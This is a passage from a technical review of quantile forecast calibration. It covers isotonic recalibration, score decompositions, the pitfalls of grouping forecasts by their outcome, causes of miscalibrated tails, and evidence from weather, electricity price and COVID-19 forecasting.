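2. Find two neighbouring groups where the τ-quantile of the outcomes is higher in the first than in the second, and merge them.
3. Recompute the τ-quantile of the merged group, and repeat until the values no longer fall anywhere.

Suppose the grocer's predicted medians were 80, 90, 100 and 110 kilograms, and demand was 84, 97, 92 and 115. The second and third outcomes are in the wrong order, so the algorithm merges them. If we use the lower of the two as their median, the result is 84, 92, 92 and 115. The diagram plots these against the four predictions. A long flat stretch in a real diagram means that higher predictions in that range did not go with higher outcomes.

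Gneiting and Resin draw bands by resampling to judge how much of the departure from the diagonal is noise. They calculate the difference between each outcome and its predicted quantile, then shift all the differences by a constant so that the forecasts have average calibration. They add randomly drawn differences back to the predictions, rerun the algorithm on these artificial outcomes, and repeat both steps 1,000 times. The middle 90% of results at each predicted value forms the band. They call the method crude because it assumes that errors are unrelated to the predicted value. *Model Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Resin, 2023) resamples differences between logarithms for household spending data, where the errors grow with the amounts.

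Drawing the artificial outcomes from the predictive distributions tests a different claim, though it seems simpler. If a forecaster's medians are right but the distributions are too narrow, the artificial outcomes will vary too little, so the band will also be too narrow and the medians may look wrong.

### Splitting the score

The average pinball loss splits into miscalibration, discrimination and uncertainty. Estimating the first two requires the recalibrated predictions from the isotonic regression. Miscalibration has an *unconditional* part, which is the reduction in loss from adding the best single constant to every predicted quantile, and a *conditional* part, which is the further reduction from the isotonic regression. A quantile calibration curve can detect only the unconditional part.

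At the 0.9 level, the unfocused forecast has a miscalibration of 0.0137, all of it conditional, whereas the miscalibration of the forecaster who always gave μ + 0.84 as the 0.9-quantile was all unconditional. The unfocused forecast's discrimination is 0.0454 and its expected loss is 0.2165.

Resin applies the split to a classic dataset that Ernst Engel published in 1857, on the incomes and food spending of 235 European working-class households. Three models predict quantiles of food spending from income, each time leaving out the household in question. At level 0.1, where uncertainty is 32.6, the results are these:

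| Model | Average loss | Unconditional miscalibration | Conditional miscalibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 17.5 | 0.0 | 5.5 | 20.6 |
| Straight line in logarithms | 15.2 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 20.6 |
| Isotonic regression | 18.3 | 0.4 | 4.7 | 19.4 |

Both straight-line models have excellent average calibration and the same discrimination. The 2.3 difference in their loss comes entirely from conditional miscalibration. A plausible cause is that poorer households spend a larger share of their income on food, and a straight line in the original units doesn't follow this pattern closely enough.

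Noise raises the conditional part, as it raises PCE. With 235 households, only about 24 should lie below the 0.1-quantile, so some of the 5.5 and some of the 3.2 is probably noise. Comparing the two values is safer than interpreting either alone, because they come from the same households.

Gneiting and Resin also split the scores of the Bank of England's inflation forecasts. At level 0.75, miscalibration generally grew and discrimination shrank as the forecast horizon lengthened. At horizons of four quarters or more, the forecasts had a higher loss than the best constant forecast.

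### Price spikes in Britain

*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* (Agrawal and O'Sullivan, November 2026) gives what looks like a dramatic example of a hidden fault. The study tested forecasts of hourly prices in Great Britain's day-ahead auction throughout 2025. Each forecast used only information available at 9:20 on the morning before delivery.

One model, LEAR-QRA, is a standard benchmark that combines linear regressions on past prices and on forecasts of demand and renewable output. Its 90% intervals covered 0.893 of the 8,759 prices. But in the 52 hours when the price went above £200 per megawatt-hour, they covered only 0.06, or three hours. Other models differed widely in those hours:

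| Model | Coverage, all hours | Coverage, hours above £200 | Pinball loss at level 0.95, all hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past prices at the same hour | 0.864 | 0.00 | 3.85 |
| LEAR-QRA | 0.893 | 0.06 | 1.70 |
| Neural network (LSTM) | 0.895 | 0.12 | 1.39 |
| Quantile regression forest | 0.917 | 0.71 | 1.22 |

The forest takes its quantiles from the past year's prices under similar conditions, so it can reproduce earlier spikes. The neural network learns a smooth relationship from data in which spikes are rare. All the models' calibration curves lay close to the diagonal. Agrawal and O'Sullivan conclude that a forecast can pass the usual check "while failing almost completely" in the hours that matter most.

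The fault may be real, but the coverage figures for the 52 hours don't establish it, because the study selected those hours by their outcome.

### Why grouping by outcome is unfair

Consider a perfect forecaster, who knows μ and gives μ + 1.28 as the 0.9-quantile. The outcome exceeds this quantile when ε is above 1.28, which happens 10% of the time. Now keep only the cases where Y = 3. An outcome that high usually needs both a high μ and a high ε. Since the two have the same distribution, each contributes half on average, so in these cases ε is normal with mean 1.5 and variance 0.5. The probability that it exceeds 1.28 is

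1 − Φ((1.28 − 1.5)/√0.5) ≈ 0.62.

The outcome therefore exceeds the perfect forecaster's 0.9-quantile in 62% of these cases. The perfect forecaster's 90% interval covers 98% of outcomes when Y = 0, 58% when Y = 3 and 11% when Y = 5. The long-run forecaster is also calibrated, but its 90% interval ends at 2.33, so it never covers an outcome of 3.

Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, gives a supermarket version. If we select the items that sold nothing on a given day, they all look over-forecast, however good the forecasts were, because any item with a chance of selling has expected sales above zero. Selecting items with unusually high sales likewise tends to make them look under-forecast.

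If people examine forecasts only after something extreme has happened, a forecaster can do well by always predicting extremes. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) simulated 10,000 outcomes from a similar model and compared a perfect forecaster with an "extremist", who adds 2.5 to every forecast. The perfect forecaster had the better CRPS over all outcomes, 0.46 against 2.05, but the extremist had the better CRPS over the highest 5% of outcomes, 0.79 against 0.96. When the forecaster's information explained most of the variation in outcomes, the perfect forecaster did better on the extreme cases too.

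Agrawal and O'Sullivan cite this work, and in response they fixed the £200 threshold before they looked at the test data. That stops anyone from choosing a threshold that makes a favourite model look better. But selecting hours by their outcome is still unfair, because nobody knew at 9:20 the previous morning which hours would end up above £200.

The 52 hours are also a small part of the year. Prices should exceed a correct 0.95-quantile in about 438 of 8,759 hours, and all 52 spikes could be among them. LEAR-QRA's intervals missed about 937 prices, including 49 of the spikes. The figure of 0.06 shows that the model rarely predicted a spike. That matters to traders, but it could mean either that the stated probabilities were wrong or that the model's inputs contained little sign of the spikes.

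The comparison between models needs similar caution, since an extremist would also have high coverage in those hours. The pinball loss at level 0.95 is better evidence because it counts every hour, including those when a model predicted a spike that never came. The forest's loss was 12% lower than the neural network's, and LEAR-QRA's was 39% higher than the forest's. These figures support the claim that the forest has the best upper quantiles of the four models, though by a much smaller margin than 0.71 against 0.12 suggests. The study gives no significance test for the difference at this level, and the loss doesn't show how much of the forest's advantage comes from calibration and how much from discrimination.

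Lerch and colleagues recommend another way to emphasise extremes without selecting them, the *threshold-weighted CRPS*:

∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

where w(z) might be 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. The weight applies to possible values z and not to cases, so a forecaster who predicts a disaster that doesn't happen still pays for it. In the simulation, with the threshold at the top 5%, this score was 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.575 for the extremist.

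### Which groups are fair?

A grouping is fair if one could have assigned each case to its group when the forecast was made. Suppose a forecaster makes full use of some body of information, so that each outcome has probability τ of being at or below its predicted quantile given that information. If the same information determines which cases belong to a group G, then

P(Y ≤ q_τ | G) = τ,

because the probability is τ for every member of the group. The formula breaks down when membership depends on the outcome.

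The grocer can therefore group days by weekday, season, the previous evening's weather forecast or the predicted quantile itself. It is unfair to group them by actual sales, by whether the shop ran out of stock, or by the actual weather if its forecast was uncertain. In finance, an analyst can group days by the previous week's volatility, but not by whether they turned out to be part of a crash.

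A suitable variable in the British data is *forecast residual load*, which is predicted electricity demand minus predicted wind and solar output and is known before the auction. In 2023 and 2024, 40.3% of prices were above £150 when forecast residual load was at least 30 gigawatts, compared with 3.5% of all prices in those years. Coverage in the 2025 hours that met this threshold would be a fair test of whether the intervals were too narrow when spikes were likely. If LEAR-QRA's coverage in those hours were far below 0.9, the model would have a real conditional fault.

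Even in a fair group, a forecast can fail either because the forecaster misused the information or because the forecaster didn't have it. The grocer's fixed order is auto-calibrated but fails on sunny Saturdays, and the remedy is to add the weather to the model.

Even with fair groups, comparing the spread of the forecasts with the spread of the outcomes can be misleading. In the example with μ and ε, the perfect forecaster's *interquartile range*, the distance between the 0.25- and 0.75-quantiles, is always 1.35. The outcomes have an interquartile range of 1.91 because μ varies from case to case. An evaluator who compared the two would wrongly conclude that the forecasts were too narrow. Evaluators can avoid this mistake by using observed frequencies, which are computed by comparing each outcome with its own forecast.

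### No guarantee for every case

Ideally, a predicted quantile would have the right probability for every input, such as each combination of a patient's age, family history and symptoms, but no method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. Barber and colleagues restate a theorem on prediction intervals that must have, say, 95% coverage for practically every input, whatever the true distribution. If inputs vary continuously, these intervals must have infinite expected length. This is because a new patient almost never matches an earlier one exactly, and without assumptions the distribution of outcomes could change abruptly at that patient's values. Similar *distribution-free* results apply to single quantiles. *Distribution-Free Conditional Median Inference* (2021) proves that capturing the median for a given input is as hard as predicting the outcome itself.

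A natural compromise is to require 95% coverage in every group that contains at least 10% of patients. Issuing 99.5% intervals easily meets this requirement. They miss 0.5% of all patients, so even if every miss fell in the same tenth of the population, that group's miss rate would be only 5%. But these intervals are much too wide for most patients, and Barber and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better. The intervals have to be this wide because the requirement applies to every group of that size, including arbitrary collections of patients who have nothing in common.

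One option is to assume that similar inputs have similar outcome distributions. Coverage for individual inputs can then become approximately right as the data grow. Another option is to name a limited collection of groups in advance, such as patients close to one another in age and symptoms. Barber and colleagues give a method with guarantees for such collections, and show that the intervals must widen as the collection becomes richer. Recent work on weaker targets includes *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025).

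Anyone who checks forecasts faces the same choice of groups. The grocer could draw a separate curve for each weekday, for each range of predicted demand, or for rainy Saturdays in June. A year has 52 Saturdays but perhaps two rainy ones in June, too few for a curve to show whether the 0.9-quantile is right on those days. The grocer has to decide which differences between days matter for the order, and which of them give groups with enough days to check.

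## Why do models get their lower and upper quantiles wrong?

When the grocer finds that the quantiles are wrong, whether on all days or only on some, the fix depends on the cause. A model that lags rising sales needs a trend term, while a model with too many inputs needs more data or fewer inputs. Some causes give the calibration curve a distinctive shape, but several produce the same shape, and a few barely affect the curve.

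### Lag behind a trend

Suppose strawberries are becoming more popular, so that mean demand rises by 0.1 standard deviations a day. The model centres each forecast on the average of the last nine days' sales. Those sales are one to nine days old, or five on average, so the forecast is centred on the mean demand of five days earlier, which is 0.5 standard deviations too low. This makes all its quantiles too low. Nau (2014) explains in *Forecasting with moving averages* that an average of m values lags by (m + 1)/2 periods.

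The effect on the curve depends on how the model sets its spread. Noise in the nine-day average adds slightly to the forecast error, so the correct standard deviation is √(1 + 1/9) = 1.05. With that spread, the observed frequencies at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 are 0.040, 0.318 and 0.790. If the model instead takes its spread from the root mean squared error of its past forecasts, which includes the bias, the spread grows to 1.17 and the frequencies become 0.029, 0.318 and 0.827. The 80% interval then covers 79.8% of outcomes, although both its ends are too low.

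If demand falls as often as it rises, the lag makes the quantiles too low for weeks and then too high for weeks. These errors almost cancel over a whole cycle. Ignoring the days around the turning points, the frequencies are 0.101, 0.500 and 0.899, which puts the curve very close to the diagonal. A plot of the errors in time order shows the problem. In Nau's example, a series with a cyclical level, an average of 19 values lagged by ten periods and produced long runs of errors with the same sign. A shorter average lags less but follows more of the noise. For a steady trend, Nau adds a constant to every forecast to offset the lag.

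Pretrained models can lag behind a trend too. *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win* (Cherif, 2026) used generated series with known trends to compare the slope of each 24-step forecast with the true slope. Chronos-Bolt's forecasts had 0.80 of the true slope for linear trends and 0.36 for exponential ones. For exponential smoothing with a trend term, a classical method, the ratios were 1.02 and 0.98. If a forecast starts at the right level and demand rises by 0.1 standard deviations a step, a ratio of 0.80 leaves the forecast almost half a standard deviation too low at step 24.

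This caution helps when trends are weak. On the half of Cherif's 36 real series with the weaker trends, Chronos-Bolt's average scaled error was 0.98, against 1.67 for exponential smoothing. On the other half, the two did not differ significantly. Chronos-Bolt's 80% intervals covered 77% of outcomes overall, but Cherif did not report the two tails separately, so it is unclear whether the lag explains the shortfall.

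Unlike a steady trend, a sudden change causes only temporary error. Suppose a rival shop closes and mean demand jumps by two standard deviations. The next forecast is two standard deviations too low, and the error shrinks steadily to zero over nine days as new sales enter the average. On those nine days, demand exceeds the predicted 0.9-quantile about 42% of the time. Over a 200-day record, however, the jump lowers the observed frequency only from 0.900 to 0.886, which is less than one standard error. Tests of when violations happen are more likely to detect the jump than the calibration curve is. If demand becomes more variable instead of higher, both tails are overconfident until the model adapts.

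### Symmetric forecasts of lopsided outcomes

Sales can't be negative, but on a few days they can be far above average. If the forecast is a normal distribution, its lower and extreme upper quantiles both tend to be too low, as with the exponential outcomes discussed earlier.

A common remedy is to transform the data. Demand is at most 140 kilograms exactly when its logarithm is at most log 140, so a model can predict the quantiles of log demand and convert each one back. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Quantile Estimation for Asymmetric Power GARCH Models*, do the same with powers of financial returns. Means don't convert this way. If the forecast of log demand is symmetric, converting its centre back gives the median demand, not the mean.

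Logarithms work well when errors are proportional, for example when demand is as likely to be double its typical value as half of it. If the outcomes are less skewed, logarithms overcorrect. The table compares normal distributions with the correct mean and standard deviation for the exponential outcomes themselves, their cube roots and their logarithms.

| Nominal level | Observed frequency, no transformation | Cube root | Logarithm |
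|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.028 |
| 0.1 | 0.000 | 0.103 | 0.103 |
| 0.5 | 0.632 | 0.509 | 0.430 |
| 0.9 | 0.898 | 0.894 | 0.945 |
| 0.99 | 0.964 | 0.989 | 1.000 |

Taking logarithms moves the overconfidence from the upper tail to the lower one, where 2.8% of outcomes fall below the predicted 0.01-quantile. It also raises the predicted 0.99-quantile from 3.3 to 11.1, when the true value is 4.6, so anyone who stocked up to that level would waste a lot. Taking cube roots gives nearly correct quantiles because it makes the distribution of these outcomes almost symmetric.

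Zero has no logarithm, so outcomes with many zeros need a model that gives zero its own probability. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* includes a dataset of car-part sales in which 79% of the values are zero. For parts that rarely sell, one model's lower quantiles were negative, so no outcome could fall below them. But the calibration curve is unreliable for this data, because so many outcomes are tied at zero that even a correct forecast's curve would be far from the diagonal.

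The direction of an outcome can also affect later uncertainty. In financial markets, a large fall tends to raise future volatility more than an equally large rise. A model that treats falls and rises alike will tend to predict too narrow a range after falls and too wide a range after rises, and these errors can partly cancel when the calibration curve pools both cases.

### Too many inputs for the data

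A model with the right form can still get its quantiles wrong because it has to estimate its coefficients. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Under-Coverage Bias in Uncertainty Estimation*, studied linear quantile regression with d inputs and n training observations. The outcome really was a linear function of the inputs plus noise, and the inputs were normally distributed. They proved that when d and n are both large and d/n is small,

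observed frequency ≈ τ − (τ − ½) × d/n

for upper quantiles, whatever the shape of the noise (provided its density is smooth). By symmetry, the same holds for lower quantiles. With 30 inputs and 300 days of data, d/n is 0.1, so the frequency at level 0.9 is about 0.86 and the frequency at level 0.1 is about 0.14. At level 0.95, outcomes exceed the predicted quantile 9.5% of the time, almost twice as often as they should.

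Errors in a model's coefficients move the observed frequencies in both tails toward 50%, because they make the predicted quantile too high for some inputs and too low for others. Suppose the noise is normal and the predicted 0.9-quantile is half a standard deviation too high for half the inputs and half a standard deviation too low for the rest. Outcomes then fall below the predicted quantile 96.3% of the time in the first group and 78.3% in the second, which averages 87.3%. The average is below 90% because outcomes become rarer further out in the tail, so lowering the quantile excludes more outcomes than raising it by the same amount adds. At level 0.1 the same errors give 21.7% and 3.7%, an average of 12.7%, while at the median they cancel and the average is 50%.

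Errors in the regression's constant can raise or lower the quantile, depending on the noise. But Bai and colleagues proved that in their setting the effect of the other coefficients always outweighs this.

Simulations in *Correcting the Coverage Bias of Quantile Regression* (Gibbs, Cherian and Candès, 2025) agree with the formula. With 300 observations, the bias at level 0.9 was visible with 15 to 30 inputs. With 90 inputs, outcomes exceeded the predicted quantile more than 20% of the time, rather than the stated 10%; the formula gives 22%.

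More flexible models can fit more of the chance variation in their training data. Bai and colleagues trained models to predict the 0.9-quantile on six real datasets. On new data, the observed frequencies were 89% to 90% for linear models, 76% to 89% for small neural networks and 63% to 88% for larger ones. At the extreme, a model has enough parameters to pass through every training outcome. Bai and colleagues proved that in a linear model with symmetric noise, the observed frequency is then about 50% at every level, because a new outcome is as likely to be above the fitted value as below it.

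### Uncertainty that the forecast leaves out

A forecaster can also get quantiles wrong by treating an estimated distribution as exact. Suppose the grocer fits a normal distribution to ten days of sales, using their average and standard deviation. If sales really are normal and independent, demand will exceed the estimated 0.9-quantile 12.6% of the time and the 0.99-quantile 2.7% of the time, averaged over possible samples. The relative error is worst far out in the tail, where the quantile depends most on the estimated spread. A suitably scaled Student's t distribution with nine degrees of freedom accounts for the uncertainty in the estimates and gives the correct exceedance rate at every level.

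Estimates of weather extremes have this problem because the data are scarce. In *Reducing reliability bias in assessments of extreme weather risk using calibrating priors*, Jewson, Sweeting and Jewson (2025) repeatedly simulated 50 annual values and fitted a generalised extreme value distribution to them by maximum likelihood. The fitted 200-year level was too low, with more than 1% of simulated years exceeding it instead of the intended 0.5%. Averaging the forecast over plausible parameter values, with a suitable Bayesian prior, removed the bias for 10 of the 12 distributions they considered. For the generalised extreme value distribution, one method greatly reduced the bias but did not remove it.

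For Bayesian forecasts from standard models, the error in the stated probability roughly halves each time the amount of data doubles. A prior that removes this error at one probability level usually leaves some at others, so Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, choose the prior that minimizes the error across all levels. Corrections fitted to past forecasts have uncertain parameters too. Siegert, Sansom and Williams (2015), in *Parameter uncertainty in forecast recalibration*, found that allowing for this uncertainty made corrected weather and climate forecasts more reliable, mainly in the tails.

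Many machine-learning forecasters train several models and use the spread of their predictions to measure uncertainty. This underestimates uncertainty when the models make similar errors. Let each model's error have variance v, and let the errors of any two models have correlation r. The variance among K models is then v(1 − r) on average, while the error of their mean has variance v(r + (1 − r)/K). With ten models and r = 0.8, these are 0.2v and 0.82v, so the ensemble's standard deviation is about half as large as it should be. Adding models doesn't fix this, because the variance of the mean's error never falls below 0.8v.

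*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) describes ten neural networks trained to imitate a slow simulation of a car's bumper beam in a crash. In one test run, nine of them made almost identical wrong predictions, and a band of two standard deviations contained the simulated displacement at only 5% of time steps, compared with 65% in another run. The time steps within a run are closely related, so the 5% reflects one large shared error rather than many separate failures.

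Ensembles whose models share parts of their network are especially prone to underestimating their errors. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested ensembles of five models that predict a robot's motion. One step ahead, the squared error was 7.6 times what the models' disagreement implied when they shared a core, and 2.6 times when they were trained independently. Both figures come from only four test trajectories. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) likewise found that the members of a BatchEnsemble, a resource-saving kind of ensemble, hardly ever disagreed when classifying handwritten digits, whereas independently trained networks often did.

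An ensemble of diverse models can still predict lower and upper quantiles that are too close together, because disagreement between the models measures only uncertainty about the model. If ten models all correctly predict a mean demand of 100 kilograms, their disagreement is zero, but demand still varies from day to day. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) notes that an ensemble needs an additional output for this remaining noise.

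### Telling the causes apart

With enough quantile levels, the calibration curve can distinguish a shift, a wrong spread and missed skewness. It can't show why the spread is wrong, and it can miss causes that make a quantile too high in some cases and too low in others, because those errors can cancel out.

| Cause | Typical pooled curve | A check that helps to identify it |
|---|---|---|
| Steady upward trend | All quantiles too low | Errors over time are mostly positive |
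| Rises and falls in turn | Close to the diagonal, or slightly too narrow | Errors come in long runs of one sign |
| Missed right skew | Low and extreme high quantiles too low, median too high | A histogram of the errors |
| Too many inputs | Both tails pulled inward | The curve for the training data is on the diagonal |
| Parameters treated as exact | Both tails pulled inward, relatively worst far out | The error shrinks with a longer training record |
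| Ensemble members too alike | Both tails pulled inward | The ensemble's mean is wrong by much more than its members differ |

A good curve on training data and a bad one on later data could also mean that conditions have changed. To distinguish this from overfitting, the grocer could fit the model without some randomly chosen days from the training period, then check its curve on those days. An overfitted model will usually fail on them too, while a model that is only out of date should do well.

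Recent evidence doesn't point to one dominant cause. Adler and colleagues found that pretrained time-series models were not systematically overconfident or underconfident, except on the patent data, where all the models were overconfident. This is evidence against the main problem being that predicted ranges are generally too narrow, but their measure, CCE, can't detect shifts. *A Comparison of Uncertainty in AI and Dynamical Climate Ensembles* (2026) also found errors in both directions, with the AI ensembles tending to be too narrow and the conventional physics-based one too wide.

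*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* sorts errors by where they occur. Among 686 combinations of model and dataset, calibration differed significantly between forecast horizons in 82% and depended significantly on the predicted value in 65%. Chance alone would give about 5%. For hourly traffic speeds in Seattle, one model's pooled PCE was only 0.008, but its observed frequencies differed from the nominal levels by up to 38 percentage points at some hours of the day. Forecasts were also often too extreme. When one model predicted pollution peaks, 27% of outcomes fell below its 0.1-quantile. Overreaction to noise in recent data would produce this pattern.

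Several causes can also act together. *Calibrated Multi-Level Quantile Forecasting* (Ding, Gibbs and Tibshirani, 2025) shows one team's weekly forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California from July 2020 to October 2022. The forecasts were too narrow and too low, especially in the upper quantiles. The team may have lagged behind fast-rising waves, or its forecasts may have been both too narrow and too symmetric. Separate calibration curves for weeks when deaths had been rising and weeks when they had been falling would help distinguish these explanations. A lag would make the quantiles too low in the rising weeks and too high in the falling weeks, while missed skewness should produce similar curves for both.

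## What have the checks found in weather, epidemic, energy and financial forecasting?

Meteorologists check quantiles by ranking outcomes among simulations, epidemiologists by reporting interval coverage, and banks by counting the days on which losses exceed a single quantile. The choice of check affects which faults are found, because some checks can detect a forecast range that is too wide or too narrow but not one that is too high or too low.

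### Weather: ranking the outcome among simulations

A weather ensemble might give 50 simulated temperatures for tomorrow instead of a few quantiles. Forecasters check it with a rank histogram, which counts how often the actual temperature takes each rank among the sorted simulated temperatures. With N simulated temperatures, the histogram has N + 1 bars, which should be equally tall. *Verification* (Thorarinsdottir and Schuhen, 2017) describes it as the discrete equivalent of the PIT histogram, so a U shape also means that the forecasts are too narrow.

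Adding up the bars from the left gives the quantile calibration curve. With nine members, each bar should hold 10% of outcomes, the first bar is the observed frequency at level 0.1, and the first two together are the frequency at level 0.2. Suppose the first and last bars hold 15% each and the other eight share the rest equally. The lowest member is then too high for a 0.1-quantile, and the highest is too low for a 0.9-quantile. Meteorologists often summarise the histogram with the *reliability index*,

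RI = Σ |f_r − 1/(N + 1)|,

where f_r is the share of outcomes with rank r. It is 0.2 in this example. *AI and physics-based weather forecasting* (2026) uses the index to rank competing forecasts, but like PCE it discards the direction of the error.

Meteorologists have known since the 1990s that raw ensembles tend to be too narrow, especially near the ground and in the first few days. The members start from slightly different estimates of the current state of the atmosphere, but they share the errors of the model that produces them. Meteorologists developed statistical corrections for ensembles largely to fix this problem.

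A second common check is the *spread-skill ratio*, which divides the standard deviation of the ensemble members by the typical error (root mean squared error) of their mean. A ratio below 1 suggests that the ensemble is too narrow. Small ensembles need a correction because the mean of a few members has sampling error. Without the correction, a perfect ensemble of nine members would have a ratio of about 0.95.

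Recent machine-learned ensembles have ratios close to 1 on average. *Stochastic climate emulation at reduced cost with ACE2.5-ERA5* (2026) tested a nine-member ensemble on the weather of 2020. From the third day, the corrected ratio was within 4% of 1 for every variable, and the rank histograms were nearly flat. Temperatures two metres above the ground fell slightly too often in the extreme ranks, so the ensemble was a little overconfident in both tails. The ensemble became too narrow when the researchers removed either of two design features that control how the model treats different spatial scales.

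Other machine-learned ensembles start out too narrow and improve further into the forecast. *Controllable Probabilistic Forecasting with Stochastic Decomposition Layers* (2025) found that histograms were U-shaped six hours ahead and flattened by days 10 to 15. IFS-ENS, the physics-based ensemble of the European weather centre ECMWF, behaved similarly, so the early narrowness also occurs without machine learning. *FourCastNet 3* (2025) reports ratios near 1 for its own model, though slightly too low between 24 and 200 hours ahead. It found that GenCast, a machine-learned ensemble from Google DeepMind, was mostly too wide.

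*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (2026) shows why the two ends of a rank histogram should be checked separately. With a calibrated ensemble of the size it tested, about 2% of outcomes should fall above every member and about 2% below every member, for a total of 4%. In forecasts one day ahead, the total ranged from 3.1% to 5.5%, depending on the variable. For the pressure pattern about five kilometres up, 3.6% of outcomes were above every member and 1.7% were below. The ensemble's lower end was therefore about right and its upper end was too low, which the study attributes to a small error in the ensemble's mean. The 5.3% total alone would suggest that the ensemble was slightly too narrow.

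Global averages can also hide errors in storms. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) examined wind forecasts for tropical cyclones. For the 2025 cyclones, GenCast and FGN, another machine-learned ensemble, had U-shaped rank histograms within the storms' footprints, with the larger excess at the top rank. Their forecasts were therefore too narrow and their predicted winds too weak, although GenCast's forecasts had been mostly too wide in the global comparison. IFS-ENS forecasts were too wide in the same storms. Judging forecasts only inside a storm's footprint comes close to selecting cases by their outcome, which makes even good forecasts look too low. But selection alone is unlikely to explain the result, because IFS-ENS did not show the same pattern.

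The result of a check can also depend on which data the forecasts are compared with. When IFS-ENS forecasts of cyclones from 2021 to 2023 were compared with ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, the predicted winds seemed too strong, probably because ERA5 is known to underestimate peak winds. *Beyond the record* (2026) found that changing the reference data could reverse the ranking of some temperature forecasts. In its tests on 2022 weather, four machine-learned ensembles scored better than IFS-ENS on temperatures beyond local records, but the probabilities they gave for broken records could be higher or lower than how often records were actually broken.

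### Epidemics: deaths

In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Teams submitted quantiles in a common format each week, and the Hub combined them into an ensemble forecast. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, evaluated 28 models that predicted weekly deaths one to four weeks ahead. The forecasts ran from late April 2020 to late October 2021. These are results for six of the models across the 50 states:

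| Model | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals | Score relative to baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 53% | 90% | 0.61 |
| UMass-MechBayes | 56% | 93% | 0.63 |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 22% | 52% | 0.75 |
| UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM | 70% | 91% | 0.83 |
| Baseline | 51% | 88% | 1.00 |
| UCLA-SuEIR | 9% | 31% | 1.37 |

The baseline uses last week's count as its median and bases its spread on past weekly changes. The score is a form of pinball loss, so lower is better.

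Each of the 28 models had 95% intervals that covered less than 95% of outcomes. Median coverage was 79% for the 95% intervals and 41% for the 50% intervals. One likely reason is that the Hub asked for forecasts that allowed for every possible change in policy and behaviour, while most models assumed a particular course of events. USC-SI_kJalpha scored 25% better than the baseline even though its 95% intervals missed almost half the outcomes, another case where a good score did not mean good calibration.

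The ensemble's 50% interval was slightly too wide and its 95% interval too narrow, as happens when outcomes have heavier tails than the forecast distribution. If its errors had been normal and centred on zero, coverage of 53% at the 50% level would mean its standard deviation was about 7% too large, and coverage of 90% at the 95% level would mean it was about 16% too small.

Models also generally predicted too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. In some waves, such as those in North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of outcomes. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered 95% or more, but only because they were very wide, and their medians were still too low at first and too high later.

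### Epidemics: cases

Case forecasts did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts for counties, states and the whole country. No team's 50% intervals covered more than 36% of outcomes at any of these scales. Only one team's 95% intervals covered at least 90% of outcomes at all three scales, and some covered as little as 23%.

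Coverage was lowest when users most needed the forecasts. In November 2020, as the winter wave began, the ensemble's 95% intervals covered fewer than half of the reported state and territory counts even one week ahead. Coverage fell below 50% again as the Delta and Omicron waves grew. The CDC stopped posting case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it posted, most locations' counts fell outside the 95% interval at every horizon.

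Teams generally predicted too few cases in rising phases and too many in falling phases, and most predicted too few at the peak. Deaths are easier to predict because reported cases are an early signal of them, while cases have no equally clear early signal. The baseline, which always predicted a flat trend, beat most teams in both rising and falling phases. Lopez and colleagues attribute this to its wider intervals.

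The results by phase need some caution because Lopez and colleagues assigned each week to a phase using an estimate of how fast the virus was spreading that week. Nobody had that estimate when the forecast was made, so this is another unfair grouping by outcome. The poor coverage over all weeks doesn't have this problem, but the 9.7 million forecasts cover only a few national waves, and neighbouring counties went through them together.

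Pooled coverage over a whole epidemic wave can be low even if every interval has the right width, because the forecasts may be too low at some times and too high at others. Errors in a regression's coefficients can lower coverage in the same way. In an epidemic, the cause could be forecasts that react late when cases start to rise or fall.

Checking each quantile separately shows more clearly whether forecasts are too high or too low. *Comparing trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 cases and deaths* (2022) did this for several ways of combining the teams' forecasts. The combined case forecasts tended to be too low, while the death forecasts were better centred but too narrow. Taking the median of the teams' quantiles generally gave lower forecasts than taking their mean, which made calibration worse for cases. The difference would arise if a few teams predicted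 very large numbers, which raise a mean much more than a median.

### Splitting the weighted interval score

The score in the Hub's evaluations is the *weighted interval score* (WIS). For K predicted quantiles, it is twice their average pinball loss:

WIS = (2/K) × (sum of the K pinball losses).

The sum can be regrouped by intervals. Let l and u be the ends of a central interval that should miss a share α of outcomes. Together, their two pinball losses equal

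The score for a prediction interval from l to u is (α/2) × (u − l), plus l − y if the outcome y is below l, or y − u if y is above u.

The first term, *dispersion*, penalizes width regardless of the outcome. The second penalizes *overprediction*, and the third penalizes *underprediction*. The median adds half its distance from the outcome to one of the last two terms.

Suppose the grocer's model predicts quantiles of 60, 100 and 140 kilograms at levels 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and demand is 155. The interval from 60 to 140 contributes 0.1 × 80 = 8 for its width and 15 for underprediction, and the median adds 27.5 to underprediction. Multiplying the sum, 50.5, by 2/3 gives a WIS of 33.7, of which 5.3 is dispersion and 28.3 is underprediction.

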